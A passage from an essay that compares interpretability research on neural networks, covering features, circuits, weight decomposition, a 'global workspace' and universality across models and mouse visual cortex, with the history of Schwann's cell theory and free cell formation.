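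This is awkward for the claim that features correspond to directions, because a curve isn't a direction. It also affects the best case for features, curve detectors. Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten features to curve detectors, which also divide a continuous quantity, orientation, into overlapping ranges. The whole family of curve detectors could be described as a loop, with each detector marking a place on it. Looking for features was still good advice here, even if features were not the fundamental unit. The researchers had first tried to study line breaks without using features and made little progress.

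### Dividing the weights instead

A newer approach looks for units in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along its vector v, and adds that amount of its vector u to the output. The pieces are trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input, and the others can be removed in any combination, even one that a search algorithm picks to do as much damage as possible.

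They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed about 205 of them at each token. In one attention layer, a piece that responds to "it" and another that responds to forms of "to be" together detect phrases like "it is".

These pieces don't seem to split. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The removal rule explains why. If training replaced one real piece with several specialised copies, the model would need only one copy at a time. But under the rule, the unneeded copies could stay switched on, and their combined output would then be too large.

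This is the closest anyone has come to a count that doesn't depend on the instrument. The researchers also rewrote by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions, which changed the model's behaviour predictably. This is the kind of test that "Zoom In" asked for. But the pieces are far from a full account of the model. With only the pieces that the method marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. A longer search also finds combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that ruin the output.

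Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that a table of weights can be divided in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the activations, and they have applied it to single tables in models as large as Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion parameters). In one test, a language model had to find the odd one out among five examples. On a table from Gemma 2, their pieces scored 0.62, while those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, no better than guessing.

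That is a serious problem for using the earlier method on large models, although it doesn't overturn the result for the small one. But Cao and colleagues bring back a dictionary whose size the researcher chooses, so their units may split as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists interpretation versus truth as an open problem.

### Can a feature exist alone?

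Schwann's second claim was that a cell is both a part of an organism and an individual. An amoeba lives its whole life as a single cell, and biologists can keep many human cells alive in a dish. A feature isn't independent in this way. It is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the weights before and after it, so the same list would usually be meaningless in another network, or even in another layer of the same one.

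A circuit comes closer than a single feature to the independence of a cell. The hand-made curve detectors sit on top of hundreds of other hand-made neurons in five layers, and this circuit can find curves in an image without the rest of InceptionV1. But it has to include everything down to the pixels, and it doesn't maintain itself or reproduce. Features and circuits may well be building blocks, but the other half of Schwann's claim, that cells have a life of their own, has no real counterpart in a network.

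### Do networks have organs?

Cells also form tissues and organs. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah asks whether neural networks have anything similar. He compares distinctive patterns of weights in later layers to tissues, and parts of a network that specialise in a task to brain regions or, at a stretch, organs.

A more recent candidate comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processes, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can access. The paper looks for something with a similar function in language models and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

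Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer's activations, and average the result over positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into scores for each token gives a list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

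In the main experiment, they removed the ten most active of these word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores for multiple-choice questions, sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.

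Performance on trivia questions, translation and summarising also fell, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's summary oversimplifies when it says that the workspace isn't involved in recalling simple facts. The paper admits that it cannot predict which tasks will need the workspace. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and it may miss content in the early layers.

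The workspace consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else, and accounts for at most 10% of their variation, so unlike an organ it has no place of its own. But the division of labour seems real. The researchers repeated the line-break task and found no numbers in the workspace while the model was simply continuing the text. When they asked for the character count, numbers appeared. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer to that question, but not where it broke its lines. A list of the features that track the count wouldn't show this difference.

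### Parts or collective laws

Some researchers would study neural networks the way physicists study gases. Physicists can calculate a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and amount without tracking its molecules. Similarly, deep learning has scaling laws that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of training data. If laws like these explain most of what matters about networks, a catalogue of features could be as unhelpful as a catalogue of a gas's molecules.

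Olah replies that researchers who start from a high-level idea and search for signs of it are likely to find illusory support. Working up from small parts makes that harder. The comparison to gases also has a problem. Gas laws work because it makes no difference which molecule is where, but replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer. A scaling law can predict a model's average error, but to explain why the model gave a particular answer, researchers need to know something about its parts.

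The workspace paper is open to Olah's objection because it began with a theory about brains and looked for a match, but its controls are a reasonable defence. The researchers used a different method to find the activations for unstated intermediate concepts, and divided them into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the workspace fixed. They also report no evidence for the self-contained specialist modules that, according to the theory, surround the workspace.

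## Recurrence and origin: universality compared with Schwann's account of how cells form

"Zoom In" sets universality opposite Schwann's theory of free cell formation, which held that cells form much as crystals do. But that theory is about how cells begin rather than where they are found, and universality is about where features turn up, so the failure of one has no bearing on the other. Schwann's thesis that plants and animals share one kind of unit is the closer counterpart of universality, and it is in the full title of his book, *Microscopical Researches into the Accordance in the Structure and Growth of Animals and Plants*.

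Olah and colleagues use this comparison to explain why universality matters. They imagine a world where every species has cells with different organelles and proteins, and ask whether biologists there would study cells in general or only those of a few important species.

"Zoom In" describes features that training has already produced, and none of its three claims is about how training produces them.

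### Free cell formation

Schleiden worked out the process in plants, and Schwann extended it to animals. It had four steps:

1. A small granule, the nucleolus, appears in a formless fluid or jelly.
2. More material gathers around the granule and becomes the nucleus.
3. A layer settles on the nucleus, and its outer surface firms up into a membrane.
4. The membrane swells away from the nucleus, and fluid fills the space between them.

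Schleiden compared the young cell at the last step to a watch glass on a watch. He thought the whole process took place inside existing cells, while Schwann thought that in animals it usually happened in the material between them.

Schleiden and Schwann inferred the sequence from still specimens. They saw bare nuclei, nuclei with a tight membrane, and larger cells with a nucleus at one side, and took these for stages of one process. Schleiden relied heavily on the embryo sac of flowering plants, where in many species the nuclei multiply before the walls form, so he really did see nuclei without cells. Schwann also liked the theory because it explained growth by ordinary physical forces, without a special force of life.

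Evidence for cell division was already in print. Barthélemy Dumortier had described it in an alga in 1832, and Hugo von Mohl did soon afterwards. In the 1840s Carl Nägeli and other botanists found that growing plants normally form new cells by division. Remak saw red blood cells dividing in chick embryos in 1841, and later followed frogs' eggs from their first division onwards. In 1852 he argued that cells forming outside other cells were as unlikely as organisms arising by spontaneous generation.

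Virchow had at first accepted free cell formation. In 1855 he adopted the rule that every cell comes from a cell, later famous as the Latin motto *omnis cellula e cellula*, and made it the basis of his theory of disease. He did not credit Remak, who complained to him about it. The French naturalist François-Vincent Raspail had already used the motto in 1825.

### The cost of the mistake

"Zoom In" treats Schwann's mistake as an acceptable consequence of stating ideas boldly, but the mistake probably helped his own research. He believed that the nucleus produced the cell, so he looked for nuclei, which are a good sign of a cell in animal tissue, where the boundaries are hard to see. By his later account, he thought of comparing plants with animals when Schleiden told him over dinner what the nucleus did in plant cells.

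The theory of free cell formation did more harm in medicine. Pathologists such as Carl von Rokitansky in Vienna held that tumours and pus formed from fluid leaked by blood vessels, and the theory seemed to support them. A doctor who believed this had little reason to ask which tissue a tumour had grown from. The theory's prestige also made it easier to set aside reports of cell division, and sixteen years passed between Schwann's book and Virchow's rule.

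So a bold claim that turns out to be wrong does less harm the sooner someone can check it. Interpretability researchers are better placed to check their claims than Schwann was, because they can save copies of a network throughout its training and don't have to guess the order of the stages.

### Curves and blur in vision networks

In 2020, the evidence for universality came mostly from two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four vision networks of different designs. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs.

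"Zoom In" calls its evidence for universality anecdotal and explains why a correlation between neurons in different networks would not be enough. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would often fire on the same photographs, although they are different features. A better test would establish that several networks have the same feature and then show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each.

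*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly did this. Spatial frequency measures how fine the detail in an image is, so fur in sharp focus has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. InceptionV1 has fifteen neurons in one early layer that fire when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Each responds most strongly to a boundary at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. They respond to a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background, but also to the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, so they are not strictly detectors of objects' edges. Later neurons combine them with other clues to detect objects' edges.

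The circuit is simple. Earlier neurons fall into two groups, one that responds to fine detail at any angle (H) and one that responds to smooth areas (L). At each position p, the weights from the two groups are nearly equal and opposite, so the detector's activation is roughly

y ≈ max(0, Σ s(p) · [H(p) − L(p)] + b)

where s(p) is positive on one side of the field and negative on the other. Swapping the signs gives a detector for the reverse arrangement.

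The same two groups fed into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In the four networks whose depths the article compares, the detectors were between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This is good evidence that circuits, as well as features, can recur across networks. But the evidence comes from an early stage of vision, where even sceptics expected networks to be similar, and all four networks learned from photographs.

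### From networks to mice

"Zoom In" proposed a harder test of universality, in which researchers would find a feature in artificial networks first and in animals afterwards. Such a finding would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence because neuroscientists already believed that brains had them. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

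A possible match came six years later from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of nerve cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They trained artificial networks to predict each cell's response to any image. Across 33,714 nerve cells from 14 mice, the median correlation between prediction and response was 0.71, after a correction for noise.

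This "digital twin" let them search for images much as feature visualization does. For each cell they generated the image predicted to excite it most, then 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 nerve cells, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting one.

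In many cells, the varied images had a common layout. One part of the cell's field of view always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. To check this, the researchers built new images with that layout, which activated the cells 86% as strongly as the varied images did. Images made from texture alone activated them only 31% as strongly.

The two parts also differed in frequency. About 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen cells preferred finer detail in the texture part, and about 5% showed the opposite. The researchers also cut photographs of birds into object and background and filled each region with stripes. Nearly all the nerve cells (99.1%) preferred an image with a boundary to one with a single set of stripes. The preferred boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2% of the cells, in stripe angle alone for 21.6%, and in both for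 38.3%.

Ding and colleagues cite the 2021 article on high-low frequency detectors and write that their finding "closely parallels" it. They had gone further in the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", but the published abstract omits that sentence.

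The discoveries came in the right order for a prediction, and the mouse researchers did not start from images designed to contain a change of frequency. The case for calling it a confirmed prediction is weaker because they ran the frequency tests in the digital twin, which is itself an artificial network, and showed only the generated images to live mice. The risk that the twin produced the result seems modest, because simulated cells of the two classic types showed almost no frequency preference under the same procedure, and a twin with a different design gave similar images.

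The larger problem is that the mouse cells match the network's detectors only loosely. The mouse cells respond to a texture on one side even when it is shifted but need a fixed pattern on the other, and nobody has shown that the network's detectors do the same. Many of the cells also respond to a change of angle. Nobody has yet found the two groups of simpler cells that one would expect from the network's circuit. The mouse study supports universality for the general strategy of finding edges by a change in fineness of detail, but not yet for a circuit.

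### Neurons and dictionaries in language models

Language models offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same model several times and change only the random weights it starts from. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five versions of GPT-2. For each neuron i in one version, they looked for the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. Some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the best match in a randomly rotated copy of the other version's layer:

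excess(i) = average over versions of [best match among neurons − best match after rotation]

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model scored above 0.5, a threshold the researchers admit is arbitrary. In the small model, the share was about 4%. The neurons that recurred usually had a clear meaning, such as a comma just before the current word or a medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training and found that these neurons appear early. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions markedly worse.

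A low count of shared neurons is weak evidence against universality, because two models could spread the same features over their neurons in different ways. Sparse autoencoders should avoid this problem, but the features they find depend partly on their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between those with 32,000 features on the much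 smaller Pythia 160M.

Because the model was the same each time, this tests the instrument. It also limits comparisons between models. If two dictionaries for one model share a third of their features, a similar overlap between dictionaries for two different models would not be evidence that the models differ.

Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched between dictionaries trained from different starting weights fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most of the transcoder features that recur are the model's own neurons. On one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary of a million features contained only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the paper's count of 20,480 neurons in the original layer. At least in that layer, the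 units that don't depend on the instrument may be the neurons researchers started with.

Stability is still worth measuring, because recurrence may help to tell learned features from artefacts where the usual interpretability scores fail. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features from an untrained GPT-2 can score well for interpretability, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but don't recur when the autoencoder is trained from different starting weights.

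### Comparing different models in 2026

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids separate dictionaries by using small adapters to translate the activations of several language models into a common form, then training one autoencoder on all of them. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 strongest features in one were also among the 32 strongest in the other (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6). The overlap was no lower for OLMo, a model left out of the autoencoder's training. One feature responded to nationalities in every model shown. This is the most direct evidence so far for shared features in language models, but some of the agreement may come from the adapters, whose purpose is to make the models comparable.

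*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features are universal only up to a rotation. On this view, if uᵢ is the direction of feature i in one model and vᵢ is its direction in another, there is a single rotation R such that

vᵢ ≈ R uᵢ for every feature i

The word "every" matters because some rotation can always turn one given direction into another. If the proposal is right, two models can contain the same features even if their weights look unrelated. The evidence comes from a two-layer model and one with 70 million parameters, so the proposal may not hold for large models.

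Other researchers compare whole layers without looking for features. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when one learns from text and another from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual measures of similarity rise with model size, whether or not the models have become more alike. They corrected for this by calculating what each measure would give if the inputs were paired at random. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but the models remained similar in which inputs they place close together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still show convergence differ from the others in more than scale, so it is not yet clear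 how to interpret the contrast.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a sharper objection. It found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. This suggests that much of the likeness comes from the models' common design, and that learning makes them diverge. But the paper uses centred kernel alignment, one of the measures Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction. Untrained models could also be alike because they have learned nothing yet.

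These results support a weaker claim than the one in "Zoom In". Some features recur reliably, especially in early vision, and different models tend to represent the same things as similar. Nobody has shown that most features of large language models recur, and it would be hard to show with current instruments that they don't.

### Ancestry and convergence

The cells of plants and animals are alike because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Virchow's rule made this explanation possible, and Darwin's theory supplied the rest. Two networks trained from separate random weights have no ancestor in common, so any likeness between them must have arisen twice. (The exception is models that developers adapt from the same earlier model, which is why comparisons between relatives are poor evidence of universality.)

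In this respect, networks resemble Schwann's theory more than they resemble real cells. Schwann thought cells formed afresh each time from unstructured material and were alike because the same laws applied everywhere. Features do form afresh in each training run, starting from random numbers. The likeness is limited, since a crystal grows by adding more of the same substance, while training changes weights to reduce errors. Still, Schwann's claim, which "Zoom In" calls horribly wrong about cells, would be roughly right about features.

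In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah instead compares universality to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. He notes that the famous cases involve abilities, whereas features are internal, so a feature recurring across networks is more like two species evolving the same chemical. A recurring circuit would be more specific still, perhaps like the same mutation occurring twice.

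The comparison leaves open what drives the convergence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines one case, how language models represent numbers. Transformers, two other kinds of network and even simple lists of word vectors all learn features that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, which suits a decimal system. But only some of the models arrange these features so that a simple classifier can read off a number's remainder, for example whether it is odd or even. The paper proves that the periods are necessary for this but not sufficient. Whether a model learns such an arrangement depends on its data, design, training method and way of splitting text into tokens. Models can learn it in at least two ways, from ordinary text or from addition problems with numbers several tokens long.

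So a feature can look universal by one test and fail a stricter one. What the models share probably comes from the data, since they were all trained on the same number system. Data may also best explain the similarity between mice and InceptionV1, which differ in design and training method but are both exposed to sharp objects against blurred backgrounds.

Whether a model forms a circuit can also depend on chance. Earlier work had found that language models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their starting weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and traced sudden successes to the moment when a model learns an attention pattern that the task needs. Larger models were more likely to succeed. A circuit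 may therefore be common among large models and rare among small ones, and a yes-or-no answer about universality would leave out this difference.

Olah's note also includes a guess, which he marks as low-confidence, about how features arise. He suspects that many neurons start to detect similar things early in training, until one does it best and the others switch to different tasks, much as one gene displaces its rivals.

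Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory in place of such guesses. They call it "learning mechanics" and hope it will explain the mechanisms inside networks as evolution explains biology, quoting the old saying that nothing in biology makes sense without evolution. The theory would start from the data, the network's design and the training rule, and explain why particular features form. Parts of it exist for simplified cases. For example, mathematicians can prove that training leads to similar internal representations in networks without the step that sets negative totals to zero. For realistic networks, Simon and colleagues list as unsolved two problems that "Zoom In" raised in 2020: how to define a feature, and in what sense models trained differently learn the same features.
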